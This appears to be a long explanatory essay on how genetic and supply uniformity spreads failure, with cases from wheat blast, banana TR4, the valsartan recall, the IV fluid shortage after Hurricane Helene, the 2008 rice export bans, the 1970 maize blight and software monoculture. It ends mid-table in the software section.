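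Treating ruin as a very large but finite harm seems to keep what is sound in the argument. If ruin would be a million times as bad as a new crop would be good, the crop is not worth a chance of ruin above one in a million. Somebody then has to judge whether the chance is above that, which for crops takes biology. Taleb and colleagues deny that they need biologists, because nobody consults a carpenter about the odds at roulette. Another of Gelman's commenters replied that a carpenter could help find out whether the wheel is fair. Taleb and colleagues also treat some natural risks as practically zero because the Earth has survived trillions of small variations, so the dispute is partly about whether the risks from modified crops belong in that group.

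### Are modified crops a risk of ruin?

Several biologists and doctors think the chance is negligible. Tagliabue (2015), in *The nonsensical GMO pseudo-category and a precautionary rabbit hole*, denies that any crop, modified or not, can spread uncontrollably across the planet. Novella considers invasive species far riskier than modified crops. Invasive species can devastate an ecosystem, but a new balance eventually forms. He adds that growing food without modified crops has drawbacks too, because it uses land, fertiliser and pesticides.

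Tagliabue also objects that "genetically modified" is not a useful category of risk. Farmers can buy herbicide-tolerant maize made either by inserting a gene or by altering the plant's DNA with radiation or chemicals, but the argument counts against only the first kind. Taleb, Bar-Yam and colleagues specify on their paper's project page, *The Precautionary Principle*, that they mean crops with transferred genes, which they put in a separate class of risk. This makes the category clearer but does not fully answer the objection, because crops altered by radiation are also recent, and their new traits also lack a long history of natural selection.

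The two sides also disagree about monoculture. Tagliabue points out that it doesn't require genetic engineering, as Indonesia's oil palms show, and that breeders cross each engineered trait into tens or hundreds of local varieties, which he considers "hardly 'monoculture'". But different varieties can still share a weakness, just as the Lumper and the other potatoes commonly grown in Ireland were all susceptible to blight. A serious flaw in a trait would affect every variety carrying it, whether the trait was engineered or spread by ordinary crossing alone. The risk therefore depends more on how many of the world's fields share the trait than on how it got into the plant.

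## How trade carries plant disease between uniform crops

The share of plants with a common weakness also determines whether a disease can spread. R₀ is the average number of new infections that one infection causes when every plant around it is susceptible. If only a share s of the plants is susceptible, each infection causes about R₀ × s new ones. The disease grows when R₀ × s is above 1 and dies out when it is below 1.

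A disease with an R₀ of 4 can keep spreading only if more than 25% of plants are susceptible. At 20%, each infection causes 0.8 others on average, so 100 infected plants lead to 80 more, then 64, and the disease dies out after about 500 infections in all. At 30%, each infection causes 1.2 others, so each round of infections is a fifth larger than the last. In a completely susceptible crop, each infection causes four others, so one infected plant leads to about a million new infections in the tenth round.

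The calculation assumes that susceptible plants are scattered evenly among resistant ones. If they all grow in one field, most spores from an infected plant land on other susceptible plants, and the disease can sweep through that field even though the regional share of susceptible plants is below 25%.

### What shipments add

The threshold matters only once the pathogen arrives. If one seed consignment in 1,000 carries it, the chance that at least one of 1,000 consignments brings it in is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. For 100 consignments, the chance is about 10%.

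An arrival may still come to nothing, because the first infected plant can die before it infects another. Write R for R₀ × s, and suppose that infected plants cause new infections and die at steady rates, so that the next event is R times as likely to be a new infection as a death. Let q be the chance that an outbreak starting from one plant dies out. After a new infection there are two infected plants, and both chains have to die out, so

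q = 1/(1+R) + [R/(1+R)] × q²

When R is above 1, the solution is q = 1/R, and the disease takes hold with probability 1 − 1/R. With an R₀ of 4, that is 75% in a completely susceptible crop, 17% when 30% of plants are susceptible, and zero at 25% or below. If each infected consignment infects one plant, the chance of at least one epidemic in a year is:

| Share of plants susceptible | 100 consignments a year | 1,000 consignments a year |
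|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 1.7% | 15% |
| 100% | 7.2% | 53% |

Increasing shipments tenfold makes epidemics ten times as frequent, and raising the susceptible share from 30% to 100% makes them 4.5 times as frequent. Doing both makes them 45 times as frequent, from one every 60 years to three every four years. The probabilities in the table rise by less because they cannot exceed 100%. At a susceptible share of 20%, extra shipments cause only more small outbreaks.

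The table treats consignments as independent, which they would not be if the infected ones all came from the same seed farm.

### Wheat blast

The fungus *Magnaporthe oryzae* causes wheat blast, a disease that bleaches ears of wheat and can leave them without grain. The fungus already caused a serious disease in rice, but the first report of it on wheat came in 1985, from the Brazilian state of Paraná.

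Widespread planting of one kind of wheat seems to have helped the wheat blast fungus move from ryegrass to wheat. *Genomic surveillance uncovers a pandemic clonal lineage of the wheat blast fungus* (Latorre, Were and colleagues, 2023) summarises the genetic explanation. Wheat with the gene *RWT3* resists strains of the fungus that make one protein, and wheat with *RWT4* resists strains that make another. Farmers had widely planted wheat that had *RWT4* but not *RWT3*. Some strains living on ryegrass made only the protein that *RWT3* detects, so they could infect this wheat. Mutations then disabled that protein, and the fungus spread to common wheat varieties as well.

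Wheat blast affects as much as 3 million hectares in South America, according to *Emergence of wheat blast in Bangladesh* (Islam, Croll and colleagues, 2016). The disease's first outbreak in Asia came in February 2016, when it affected 15,471 hectares in eight districts of Bangladesh. By the paper's detailed figures, that was about 15% of the wheat in those districts and only 3% of the country's 498,000 hectares of wheat, although the abstract puts it at about 16% of the national wheat area.

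The disease infected 70% of wheat fields in Meherpur but 0.2% in Pabna, and average yield losses in affected districts ranged from 5% to 51%. Because the fungus can survive in seed, the government burned all its seed farms in those districts, about 355 hectares. Zambia detected the disease in 2018.

Within weeks of the Bangladeshi outbreak, Islam and colleagues sequenced genetic material from infected leaves and found that the fungus was closest to strains from Brazilian wheat. Latorre and colleagues later compared 537 samples of the fungus worldwide at 84 positions in its genome. All 13 samples from Zambia matched all 71 from Bangladesh at every position, as well as B71, a 2012 sample from Bolivia.

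Strains that match at 84 positions can still differ slightly, so Latorre and colleagues also compared 71 whole genomes. They first tested whether the B71 group was clonal, meaning descended from one ancestor without sexual mixing. Sex shuffles genetic variants, so two variants far apart on a chromosome are less likely to be inherited together than two close together. The South American strains showed this pattern, but the B71 group did not, as expected of a clonal group. Latorre and colleagues then built a family tree, in which the Zambian and Bangladeshi samples formed separate branches with different South American relatives. This suggests that the fungus reached Africa and Asia separately rather than spreading from one to the other.

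The evidence that grain trade carried the wheat blast fungus is much weaker. Genomes show which strains are related but not how they travelled, and neither team traced the fungus to a shipment. Islam and colleagues did not determine the route, and Latorre and colleagues could not rule out an unsampled source outside South America. Rhodes (2023), in *Genomic surveillance urgently needed to control wheat blast pandemic spreading across continents*, writes that the disease spread through international trade, but cites an earlier review for this and offers no new evidence.

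Infected seed or grain is still the most likely source, since the fungus survives in seed and an ocean separates South America from both outbreaks. But a small packet of seed in a traveller's luggage would leave the same genetic pattern as a commercial cargo. Seed also poses a greater risk than grain, because farmers sow it, while most imported grain goes to a mill.

Latorre and colleagues estimate that the Asian branch of the fungus originated between 2009 and 2012 and the African branch between 2010 and 2015, in both cases years before anyone noticed an outbreak. The fungus may have spread undetected, or each branch may have begun to diversify before it left South America. Either possibility makes it hard to match an outbreak to a particular shipment.

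The travelling fungus is nearly uniform, which gives breeders an opportunity. Latorre and colleagues tested 14 samples from Zambia and Bangladesh, and none could infect wheat carrying a resistance gene called *Rmg8*. All 30 samples they exposed to strobilurins, a common group of fungicides, were sensitive. But they easily obtained a fungicide-resistant mutant in the laboratory. They also found that the Zambian fungus can mate with a relative that attacks African finger millet, which could produce new combinations of traits. The researchers therefore advise breeders to combine *Rmg8* with other resistance genes. In the short term, they suggest planting *Rmg8* wheat in regions next to affected countries to slow the spread by lowering the share of susceptible wheat there.

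### Bananas and TR4

Cultivated bananas are mostly sterile, so growers propagate them from pieces of existing plants, which makes the plants of one variety nearly identical genetically. In the first half of the twentieth century, the export trade relied on a variety called Gros Michel. Fusarium wilt, a disease caused by a soil fungus, then ruined plantations across Central America and the Caribbean. The trade survived by switching to Cavendish, a single group of clones that resisted the strain responsible (race 1). Cavendish now makes up 99% of exports and more than 40% of all bananas grown, according to *Comparative genomics-based development of a LAMP assay*, a paper on a field test for the disease.

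In 1992 scientists in South-East Asia identified tropical race 4 (TR4), a strain that also attacks Cavendish bananas and has no cure. Victor Prada of the United Nations' World Banana Forum said the fungus persists in soil for decades and growers have no effective way to control it once it is established (*FAO scientists warn banana disease remains major threat to plantations worldwide*, The Star, 2026).

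TR4 travels in planting material, soil and water, and on tools, boots and machinery. The European and Mediterranean Plant Protection Organization (EPPO) does not list banana fruit as a pathway. The danger therefore comes mainly from plants, people and equipment moving between plantations, and a country could import bananas for decades with little risk to its own growers.

Trade can also spread disease risk indirectly. *The Evolving Threat of Fusarium Wilt TR4*, a study of northern Vietnam, describes how large Cavendish plantations expanded in the Mekong region after the disease reduced production in southern China. Vietnam's banana output rose from 1.8 to 2.5 million tonnes between 2012 and 2022, and most of its exports went to China. This helped maintain China's banana supply, but it also put more of the same susceptible crop near an infected region.

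By late 2026, scientists or officials had confirmed TR4 in at least 29 countries and territories:

| Region | Countries and territories |
|---|---|
| South, South-East and East Asia | Bangladesh, China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Nepal, Pakistan, Philippines, Taiwan, Thailand (since eradicated), Vietnam |
| Middle East | Israel, Jordan, Lebanon, Oman, Türkiye |
| Africa | Comoros, Mayotte, Mozambique |
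| Latin America | Colombia, Ecuador, Peru, Venezuela |
| Oceania | Australia, Micronesia, Tonga |

Other counts are lower. In *Navigating Fusarium wilt of bananas*, Rouard, Blomme and colleagues (2026) counted 23 countries as of March, and some of the gap may come from how they treated territories and eradicated outbreaks. All such lists lag behind the outbreaks. EPPO's *First report of Fusarium oxysporum f. sp. cubense tropical race 4* announced the Nepalese outbreak in June 2026, two years after the first detection there. In Bangladesh, symptoms appeared in five districts in early 2025, and EPPO reported the outbreak in August 2026.

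Latin America supplies about two thirds of the bananas traded worldwide. TR4 reached Colombia in 2019, Peru in 2021 and Venezuela in 2023. In December 2025 Ecuador, the largest exporter, confirmed it on a seven-hectare farm. The government declared a six-month emergency, according to the International Plant Protection Convention (IPPC, 2025). Espinoza Gutiérrez (2026) reports in *Ecuador confirms second TR4 case, activates massive nationwide contingency plan* that officials found a second case seven months later, on a property bordering the first.

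Some bananas resist TR4. Rouard and colleagues reviewed 11 studies covering 170 bananas from a genebank in Leuven, Belgium, and selected 37 resistant ones, 9 wild and 28 cultivated, which growers and breeders can order. Resistance can depend on where a plant grows. One plantain resisted the disease in trials in the Philippines and China but did not in India. Taiwanese researchers have also selected variants of Cavendish with partial resistance.

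Many plantains and some East African cooking bananas are resistant too, so the threat to people who eat bananas as a staple varies with what they grow. Exporters have less choice because they want a fruit that shoppers will accept as a Cavendish. *Chiquita sees banana breakthrough with breedable Cavendish* (Gutiérrez, 2026) reports that Chiquita's breeding venture, Yelloway, has a prototype that resists TR4. In November 2026 the company announced a fertile version of Cavendish, which breeders can cross with resistant plants.

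Peter Stedman, Chiquita's sustainability director, calls TR4 an existential threat that could wipe out Cavendish within a decade or only after another century. That range is too wide to plan around, and Chiquita has an interest in promoting its new bananas. Stedman says any replacement must match the taste and look of Cavendish. If one resistant variety meets that standard, the trade could soon depend on a third uniform banana. Growing several varieties with different resistance genes would avoid this, even if shoppers couldn't tell them apart.

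### Long-distance movement and aggressive strains

Trade may also change which strains of a disease survive. Rauch and Bar-Yam (2006) studied this in *Long-range interactions and evolutionary stability in a predator-prey system*, using a computer model that applies to predators and prey or to pathogens and hosts.

The model is a grid in which each site is empty or holds one host, either healthy or infected. At each step, a healthy host spreads into each neighbouring empty site with probability g. An infected host passes the disease to each healthy neighbour with probability τ and dies with probability v. Sometimes τ changes slightly when the disease spreads, so more and less infectious strains compete.

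In a model where any host can infect any other, the most infectious strain keeps outcompeting the others. Under most parameter settings, infectiousness (τ) rises until the disease has killed so many hosts that it dies out. When infection passes only between neighbours on a grid, a highly infectious strain kills the hosts around it and dies out, while milder strains survive elsewhere.

Rauch and Bar-Yam then redirected a fraction of the links between neighbours to random sites, most of them far away. With a few such links, hosts and disease still coexisted for 100,000 generations. Above a critical fraction, aggressive strains could reach new hosts before dying out, and they replaced the milder strains everywhere. The disease then killed most of the hosts, and sometimes all of them, and died out as a result.

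The critical fraction was 0.1% of links when g was 0.05 and v was 0.2, but 45% when hosts spread four times as readily. In another version, which is closer to a pathogen travelling in cargo, only the disease could make long jumps. The critical fraction was then 0.5% in the first case, and there was no limit in the second. We therefore cannot tell from the model how close real farming is to a critical point.

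The suddenness of the model's collapse may carry over to real crops. A system that has coped with much long-distance movement can collapse after a little more, so a safe record at today's level of trade is weak evidence that more trade would be safe. The critical fraction was also lower when hosts grew in larger unbroken patches. By Rauch and Bar-Yam's fitted formula, patches four times as large could tolerate only an eighth as many long links. This suggests that large uniform fields make long-distance shipments more dangerous, although patch size in the model depends on how fast hosts spread and die, not on what farmers plant.

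Taleb, Bar-Yam and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the whole planet. They argue that oceans, deserts and mountains used to stop local disasters from spreading, and that modern transport has weakened those barriers.

In the model, hosts never evolve resistance, and nobody breeds more resistant ones, sprays them, inspects shipments or switches crops. Rauch and Bar-Yam justify leaving out host evolution when a new disease evolves much faster than its hosts, but breeders and inspectors can also act quickly. Every host is equally susceptible, so the model cannot show how much a mixture of varieties would help. A strain in the model also disappears when its last host dies, whereas TR4 can survive in the soil.

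Wheat blast doesn't clearly fit the model either. The lineage that reached Asia and Africa is easier to control than many of its relatives. Latorre and colleagues compared it with 35 other South American genomes. All 35 had variants that at least partly overcome *Rmg8*, and 12 had a mutation for fungicide resistance. Although these traits are not the same as infectiousness, the comparison provides no evidence that long-distance travel favoured the most dangerous strain.

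### Why quarantine and distance often work

Quarantine can lower both the number of infected arrivals and the number of infections that follow each one. In a uniform crop with an R₀ of 4, an outbreak shrinks if inspectors destroy infected plants early enough to prevent more than three quarters of the infections those plants would have caused.

A 2019 national survey in Thailand found the fungus TR4 on Cavendish banana farms in two confined areas of Chiang Rai province, and officials began an emergency plan. The IPPC's *Detection of Fusarium oxysporum f. sp. cubense tropical race 4 in Thailand* (2019) now lists the pest as eradicated. Eradication can take more than one attempt. EPPO's index of notices, *Fusarium oxysporum f. sp. cubense Tropical race 4*, includes a 2018 report of an incursion and eradication in Israel, but EPPO's later account describes the disease there as still under eradication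 measures.

Quarantine suits TR4 because the fungus moves slowly through soil and mostly needs people to carry it farther. Wheat blast spores travel on the wind, so burning infected fields is less certain to stop them. The Indian state of West Bengal, next to Bangladesh, has used "wheat holidays", in which farmers temporarily stop growing wheat. This leaves no susceptible wheat in their fields, but the farmers lose a crop. Rhodes also warns that strict border controls could disrupt markets and raise food prices.

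Distance has slowed the spread of both diseases for decades. The first known outbreak of wheat blast in Asia came 31 years after the disease first appeared in Brazil, and TR4 reached Latin America 27 years after scientists identified it. Most infections travel only short distances, so they rarely start epidemics on other continents, and inspectors can concentrate on the few kinds of cargo that can carry them that far.

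Inspection usually delays a disease rather than keeping it out. If it reduces infected consignments from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, the chance that 1,000 consignments bring the pathogen falls from 63% to about 10%, but after 10,000 consignments the chance is 63% again. The delay helps if breeders use it to prepare resistant plants. The international banana companies mostly didn't use it that way, because they had abandoned research on wilt after Cavendish solved the problem of race 1. Chiquita's breeding venture began in 2020, the year after TR4 reached Colombia.

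## How one supplier's failure reaches every buyer, and why replacements run short

A supplier can fail all its buyers at once by sending them a defective product or sending nothing. Buyers notice a missing delivery within days, but they can use a defective product for years because it may look and work as it should. Once someone finds the defect, the usual response is to withdraw the product, which leaves buyers with a shortage as well.

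### The valsartan recall

Valsartan is a medicine for high blood pressure and heart failure. Many firms sell it under their own names, but in the 2010s a large share of them bought the active ingredient from one Chinese company, Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical. In November 2011 Huahai approved a new manufacturing process meant to produce more valsartan at a lower cost. In a warning letter, *Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical* (2018), the US Food and Drug Administration criticised the company for not properly assessing whether the change could create toxic by-products.

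Huahai's process for making valsartan created an impurity, N-nitrosodimethylamine (NDMA), which causes cancer in animals and probably in people. One step used azide, a reactive chemical, and Huahai destroyed the leftover azide with nitrous acid. The European Medicines Agency's *Assessment report* (2019) describes how this could produce NDMA. Dimethylformamide, a common solvent, can break down at high temperature into dimethylamine, which reacts with the acid to form NDMA.

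Huahai's routine tests did not detect NDMA. Charts from 2012 show an unexplained peak about where NDMA would appear, and the company told inspectors that it had dismissed such a peak as noise. The contamination became known only after a customer complained in June 2018 about an unknown peak, roughly six years after the new process began.

The problem was very unlikely to show up sooner in patients' health. *Background on cases of sartans with N-nitrosamine impurities* (Spinei, 2019) gives the European agency's worst-case estimate as 29.5 extra cancers per 100,000 patients, including those from a related contaminant. A million patients with that exposure would have about 295 extra cancers, but a doctor treating 100 of them would expect about 0.03. About half of those 100 patients would get cancer at some point anyway.

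The recalls began in early July. CBS News' *Common Heart Drug Recalled In 22 Countries For Possible Cancer Link* reports that the first recalls covered about 2,300 batches. The United States followed a week later. In Germany, 16 companies recalled more than 30 products, which had made up 45% of the valsartan market. South Korea had 219 valsartan products on sale, and Pink Sheet (2018) reports that 115 of them, from 54 companies, contained Huahai's ingredient.

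Huahai was thus a hidden shared supplier, and even regulators had trouble tracing its customers. They had records of who supplied each medicine, but Europe had no central database linking ingredient makers to finished medicines (O'Donnell, 2019, *Incident Management*). Manufacturers also couldn't readily tell which batches of the ingredient were in which batches of tablets.

Splitting orders between suppliers would not necessarily have helped, because several separate companies had the same kind of flaw in their chemistry. By the end of January 2019, European authorities had suspended the certificates of seven valsartan makers in China, India and Mexico, after a review of which manufacturing processes could form NDMA or similar chemicals. South Korea's government banned another 59 medicines from 22 firms because of a Korean supplier, Daebong LS. The Korea Times (2018) reports that Daebong's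 valsartan contained up to 4.89 parts per million of NDMA, against a limit of 0.3, while Huahai's contained up to 112.1.

### When patients switch together

Regulators told patients not to stop taking valsartan until they had a replacement, because untreated heart disease was the greater danger. Several similar medicines were available. *Impact of angiotensin receptor blocker product recalls on antihypertensive prescribing in Germany* (Rudolph, Enners et al., 2020) analysed 290.8 million prescriptions and found that valsartan use had fallen by 64% by spring 2019. Most patients seem to have moved to candesartan, whose use had risen by 73% by the end of the year.

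Candesartan then became hard to get. German insurers sign contracts with particular manufacturers, and pharmacists record when they cannot supply the contracted version. For candesartan, they did so on 1,400 prescriptions in June 2018 and 406,100 in November 2019. They could usually supply another version instead, and total use of this class of medicines kept growing.

The alternatives could easily have had the same flaw. More than half of the companies selling candesartan in Europe told EMA that making the drug involved steps that might form NDMA or similar chemicals. Tests found no unsafe levels, probably because the risky step often comes early and later purification removes the contaminants. In the United States, many patients switched from valsartan to losartan, but manufacturers recalled some batches of losartan that autumn.

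Even so, most American patients kept taking their medicine. *Adherence, Switches, and Drug Spending After Angiotensin Receptor Blocker Recalls and Shortages* (Callaway Kim, Roberts and colleagues, 2025) compared 13.8 million users of the three recalled drugs with 23.4 million users of similar drugs. In the first 90 days, the share of patients switching medicines more than tripled, but the share of days on which patients had medicine changed by less than one percentage point, and spending hardly changed. However, only 23% of the patients on recalled drugs had been taking valsartan, so the average could hide gaps in valsartan users' treatment. In a Canadian study that Rudolph and colleagues cite, 10.7% of patients on recalled valsartan had not collected any replacement after three months.

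### Intravenous fluids after Hurricane Helene

Hospitals have fewer alternatives to intravenous (IV) fluids, the sterile salt or sugar solutions they drip into patients' veins. A patient who can drink may not need a drip, but a patient in septic shock does. A single North Carolina factory owned by the medical company Baxter made about 60% of the US supply, or 1.5 million bags a day, according to the American Hospital Association's notice *Baxter Provides Updates on Efforts to Increase Access* (2024). Hurricane Helene flooded the factory in late September 2024.

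Saline, sterile water and a sugar solution were already in short supply before the storm (North Carolina Board of Pharmacy, 2024). Baxter stopped some shipments and rationed the rest based on medical need and what each hospital had ordered in the past.

Gorgens, Alshadad and colleagues (2026), in *The impact on healthcare facilities of the 2024 IV fluids shortage*, invited about 200 hospital experts to describe how the shortage affected their hospitals. Only 17 replied, so the results are a rough guide. None of their hospitals ran out, but five cancelled non-urgent operations. On average, the hospitals cut their use of fluids by 40%. About half had arranged a backup supplier, and most of these got some extra fluid that way, but none got enough to end its shortage.

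If a factory that makes 60% of the supply stops production, the other suppliers have to make two and a half times their usual amount to replace it. Even if every hospital cuts its use by 40%, those suppliers still have to make one and a half times their usual amount. A backup contract that works well when one hospital loses its usual supplier works much less well when thousands of hospitals call their backups in the same week.

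Using less fluid was one of the better responses to the shortage. *Resource management and clinical outcomes during a national intravenous fluid shortage* (Johnson, Fox and colleagues, 2026) covers 15,847 admissions to a hospital in Utah. Staff stopped giving fluids routinely, for example to patients who could drink, and use fell from 5.5 to 3.5 bags per admission. Deaths did not change significantly and patients went home about half a day sooner, though slightly more of them developed kidney injury. Because the study compared one hospital before and after the change, other changes could have contributed to these results. A similar effort in children's intensive care units did not reduce use (*Post-hurricane fluid conservation measures fail to reduce IV fluid use*).

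Foreign factories supplied more. Baxter drew on seven of its other plants, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Baxter Shares Updates as 1,000 Employees Return to Work*, and the FDA temporarily allowed imports from five sites in Canada, China, Ireland and the UK. Becker's Hospital Review's *Baxter aims to import 18K tons of product* reports that the first shipments from Spain and Mexico had arrived by mid-October. Having plants in several countries helped here, but it would not have if they had all used the same faulty bag design.

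The factory recovered well before the supply did. The dates below come from ASHE's *8 of 10 Baxter manufacturing lines restarted*, Baxter's *Hurricane Helene Summary* (2025) and AHA's *FDA announces end to IV saline solution shortage*:

| Date | Progress |
|---|---|
| Late September 2024 | The flood stops production |
| 19 December 2024 | Restarted lines represent 85% of the factory's capacity |
| February 2025 | Output returns to its level before the hurricane |
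| 13 May 2025 | Baxter announces the end of rationing for nearly all the factory's IV fluids |
| 8 August 2025 | The FDA declares the saline shortage over, with some other fluids still short |

Part of the delay comes from rebuilding stocks, which hospitals and distributors can do only when factories produce more than hospitals use. If they need to replace 30 days' worth of supply and factories produce 10% more than hospitals use, rebuilding takes 300 days.

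### The 2011 earthquake in Japan

Shortages can also hurt firms that never bought from the failed supplier. Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2021) measured this in *Supply Chain Disruptions*, a study of the earthquake and tsunami that struck north-eastern Japan in March 2011. They used a credit agency's records of which Japanese firms bought from which others to find firms outside the disaster area that had a supplier or customer inside it. They then compared those firms' sales growth with that of similar firms, also outside the area, that had neither.

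Over the following year, firms with a supplier in the disaster area grew about 3.6 percentage points less than they otherwise would have, and firms with a customer there grew about 2.9 points less. Firms two or more links away also lost sales, but less. The four worst-hit prefectures produced under 5% of Japan's output, yet Carvalho and colleagues estimate that the disaster reduced national growth by 0.47 percentage points the next year.

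The comparison between firms is stronger evidence than the national figure, because a firm in Osaka could not have foreseen the earthquake when it chose its suppliers. The national figure depends on a model of how easily firms can replace one input with another. The records also show who traded with whom but not how much, so a vital supplier counts the same as a minor one.

The damage also reached the United States. *Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks* (Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar, 2019) reports that output at Japanese-owned factories there fell roughly in line with their imports from Japan, which suggests that the factories found hardly any replacements in the first months. A car factory that lacks one part cannot make up for it with more of another.

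### The race for substitutes

When a supply fails, buyers usually draw on their stocks first. As the stocks shrink, each buyer has good reason to order more than it needs, in case none is available next month. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use 100 bags of fluid a day and keep enough for ten days. If they all decide to keep enough for twenty, they order an extra million bags, or ten days' supply, and no patient gets any more fluid. Suppliers can prevent some of this over-ordering by rationing buyers according to their past orders, as Baxter did.

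If nobody rations the product, its price rises. This attracts new supply but also encourages anyone with stock to wait for a better price. Governments of exporting countries may then restrict sales abroad to protect their own people. Those restrictions lower prices at home and raise them everywhere else, which gives other exporting countries a reason to do the same.

Rice ran short on the world market in 2007 and 2008 even though the world harvest had not failed. India restricted exports in October 2007 because wheat had become expensive and it wanted to keep more rice for its public food programme. Vietnam and other exporters followed. The Philippines, then the largest importer, hurried to buy large amounts at rising prices, while traders, farmers and households held on to their stocks. The price of Thai rice rose from under $400 a tonne in late 2007 to about $1,000 in spring 2008.

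The international market for rice is small, which made it easy to disrupt. Only about 7% of the world's rice was traded internationally at the time, so if exporters held back an amount equal to 2% of world production, importers would lose more than a quarter of their imports.

In *Export Restrictions and Price Insulation During Commodity Price Booms*, Martin and Anderson (2012) measured how far governments had kept domestic prices from following world prices, then calculated how much this raised world prices. They estimated that these trade policies accounted for about 45% of the increase in the world price of rice between 2006 and 2008, and about 30% of the increase for wheat. In a related calculation, Anderson and Nelgen (2012) put the share for rice at about 40%.

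These estimates include importers that cut their tariffs as well as exporters that restricted sales. Cutting a tariff pushes up the world price, as an export ban does, because it encourages people to keep buying when rice is scarce. Martin and Anderson compare the result to a stadium, where standing up gives one person a better view but helps nobody when the whole crowd does it. Poor countries that depend on imports and cannot afford to subsidise food are hurt most.

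The price of rice began to fall in May 2008, when news spread that Japan might sell rice from its reserves to the Philippines. It fell before any of that rice had shipped. Buyers had been competing partly out of fear, and knowing that a large stock was available made buying less urgent.

### The 1970 maize epidemic

American maize in 1970 had a real shared weakness, and a disease found it. Yet the country had largely recovered a year later.

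The weakness came from a method of saving labour. Companies produce hybrid seed by planting two lines of maize together and letting one pollinate the other. The plants that will bear the seed must not pollinate themselves, so workers used to remove their tassels, the male flowers, by hand. In the 1950s companies began using plants with Texas cytoplasm, which produce no working pollen. A maize plant inherits its cytoplasm, the part of each cell outside the nucleus, from its mother, so breeders could put Texas cytoplasm into hybrids that differed in almost every other way. By 1970 about 85% of US maize had it.

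Farmers could choose among many hybrids with different names, heights and ripening dates. But Texas cytoplasm made plants extremely sensitive to a toxin produced by a new strain of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight. Researchers in the Philippines had reported in 1961 that plants with this cytoplasm were unusually susceptible to the disease, but American companies kept using them. In the warm, wet summer of 1970, the blight spread from the South into the main maize-growing states.

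The country lost about 15% of its crop, worth roughly $1 billion, and some southern farmers lost everything. Average yields fell from 85.9 bushels an acre in 1969 to 72.4 in 1970. In 1971 they were 88.1, higher than before the epidemic.

Seed companies still had versions of their lines with normal cytoplasm, which resisted the new strain. Over the winter they multiplied these in Hawaii, Florida, the Caribbean and Central and South America, where maize could still grow. There wasn't enough for everyone in 1971, so many farmers planted mixtures of resistant and susceptible seed, or susceptible seed alone. Drier weather in much of the region also held the disease back, so the new seed was only partly responsible for that year's harvest. By 1972 companies had enough normal seed to abandon Texas cytoplasm, and they went back to removing tassels.

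### What recovery depends on

The maize growers recovered because a different stock had survived and seed companies could multiply it in time. Ireland had no such stock in 1846. A seed bank can preserve a resistant plant, but growers must first turn a few packets of seed into a crop large enough to feed people.

How long replacement takes depends on how fast the stock multiplies. Suppose there is enough resistant seed for one field in 10,000. If each field of maize yields enough seed to plant 100 fields, growers can replace the whole crop after two seasons. With potatoes, which multiply perhaps tenfold each season, they need four. Growing an extra crop each winter in another climate halves the wait in both cases, provided the seed can cross the border.

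Medicines depend more than seed does on spare capacity that already exists, because seed can be multiplied but factories have to be built. Baxter could get IV fluids from plants abroad within weeks because those plants were already making them. If it had needed to build a new factory and get it approved, hospitals would have waited years.

Buyers also need enough supplies to last until replacements arrive. In 1970 the United States still harvested about 85% of a normal maize crop, and most of its maize went to livestock, which could eat other grain. The Irish poor had no other food to fall back on when the potato crop failed.

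## Shared software and encryption: failures that spread in hours

Software companies can replace a product far faster than seed growers or drug makers can. Once a new version is ready, a company can copy it for every customer at almost no cost and deliver it worldwide within minutes, whether it fixes a defect or introduces one.

Copies of a program are also more alike than plants of one variety. Fields of Lumper potatoes differed in soil and weather, and the blight reached them on different days. Computers running the same version of a program share its flaws, so whatever breaks one will probably break the others unless their settings differ. An attacker who finds such a flaw can also choose when to use it, and can wait for a holiday, when few technicians are at work, to strike thousands of companies on the same afternoon.

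### The case against a software monoculture

According to Geer's *monoculture on the back of the envelope*, the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest was probably the first to apply the word "monoculture" to computing, in 1997. The idea became well known through *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), in which seven security specialists criticised the dominance of Microsoft Windows. By one estimate, Windows then had more than 97% of its market. A trade association that had warned about Microsoft during the US antitrust case published the paper, though it said the seven had reached their conclusions independently.

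Geer and colleagues argued that an attack can endanger a whole society in two ways. It can hit a machine that nothing else can replace, such as one that handles emergency calls. There are few of these, so experts can guard them. An attack can also spread from one ordinary computer to the next, through homes and offices where hardly anyone is an expert. Such attacks spread quickly because nearly every computer they reach has the same flaws. Spare machines protect a company against random breakdowns, but spares with the same flaw fail in the same attack. Geer and colleagues therefore wanted more kinds of machine in use.

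They did not expect repairs to keep up. Microsoft had issued 39 patches (software fixes) in 2003 by mid-September, about one a week. Many home users didn't know how to install them, and operators of critical systems hesitated in case a patch broke something. In January 2003 the Slammer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, spread through a flaw that Microsoft had patched six months earlier.

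Capping an operating system's share of computers would limit how many machines one flaw could disable, but it would not necessarily stop an attack from spreading. Geer and colleagues therefore claimed too much when they said that a cap of half the computers in a government or a critical industry would "moot monoculture risk". The Slammer worm infected about 75,000 machines, fewer than one in 50,000 internet addresses, yet at first the number doubled every 8.5 seconds because each infected machine contacted so many others. With half as many vulnerable machines, it would have doubled about every 17 seconds and still reached most of them within the hour. A worm that fast would die out only if the share of susceptible machines were far below 50%.

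Part of their case was about the quality of Microsoft's software rather than how many people used it. They estimated from the size of Microsoft's code that it should have 15 to 35 times as many flaws as its competitors' products, but they did not count the flaws. Even excellent software has a few flaws, and if everyone uses it, everyone shares them.

Freedom to Tinker (2004), a technology policy blog, called the extra danger of using a popular product the "monoculture penalty". Attackers prefer common products as targets, and attacks on them spread more easily. This gives buyers some reason to choose a rarer product, but those who choose the popular one don't bear the danger they add for everyone else. Few buyers switched, and three years after the paper, Windows still had 97% of the desktop market. eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* reports that businesses expected diversification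 to cost more than it was worth.

### What diversity does and does not stop

Some security researchers also thought the case for diversity was too simple. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, argued that a monoculture can be a sensible defence if each copy of the software varies automatically in ways that matter to attackers. They had organised a workshop in 2007 for the US Air Force, which planned to put virtually the same software on all its new desktop computers. The workshop's report, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008), sorts attacks by what they exploit:

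| What the attack exploits | If all machines are alike | If machines differ |
|---|---|---|
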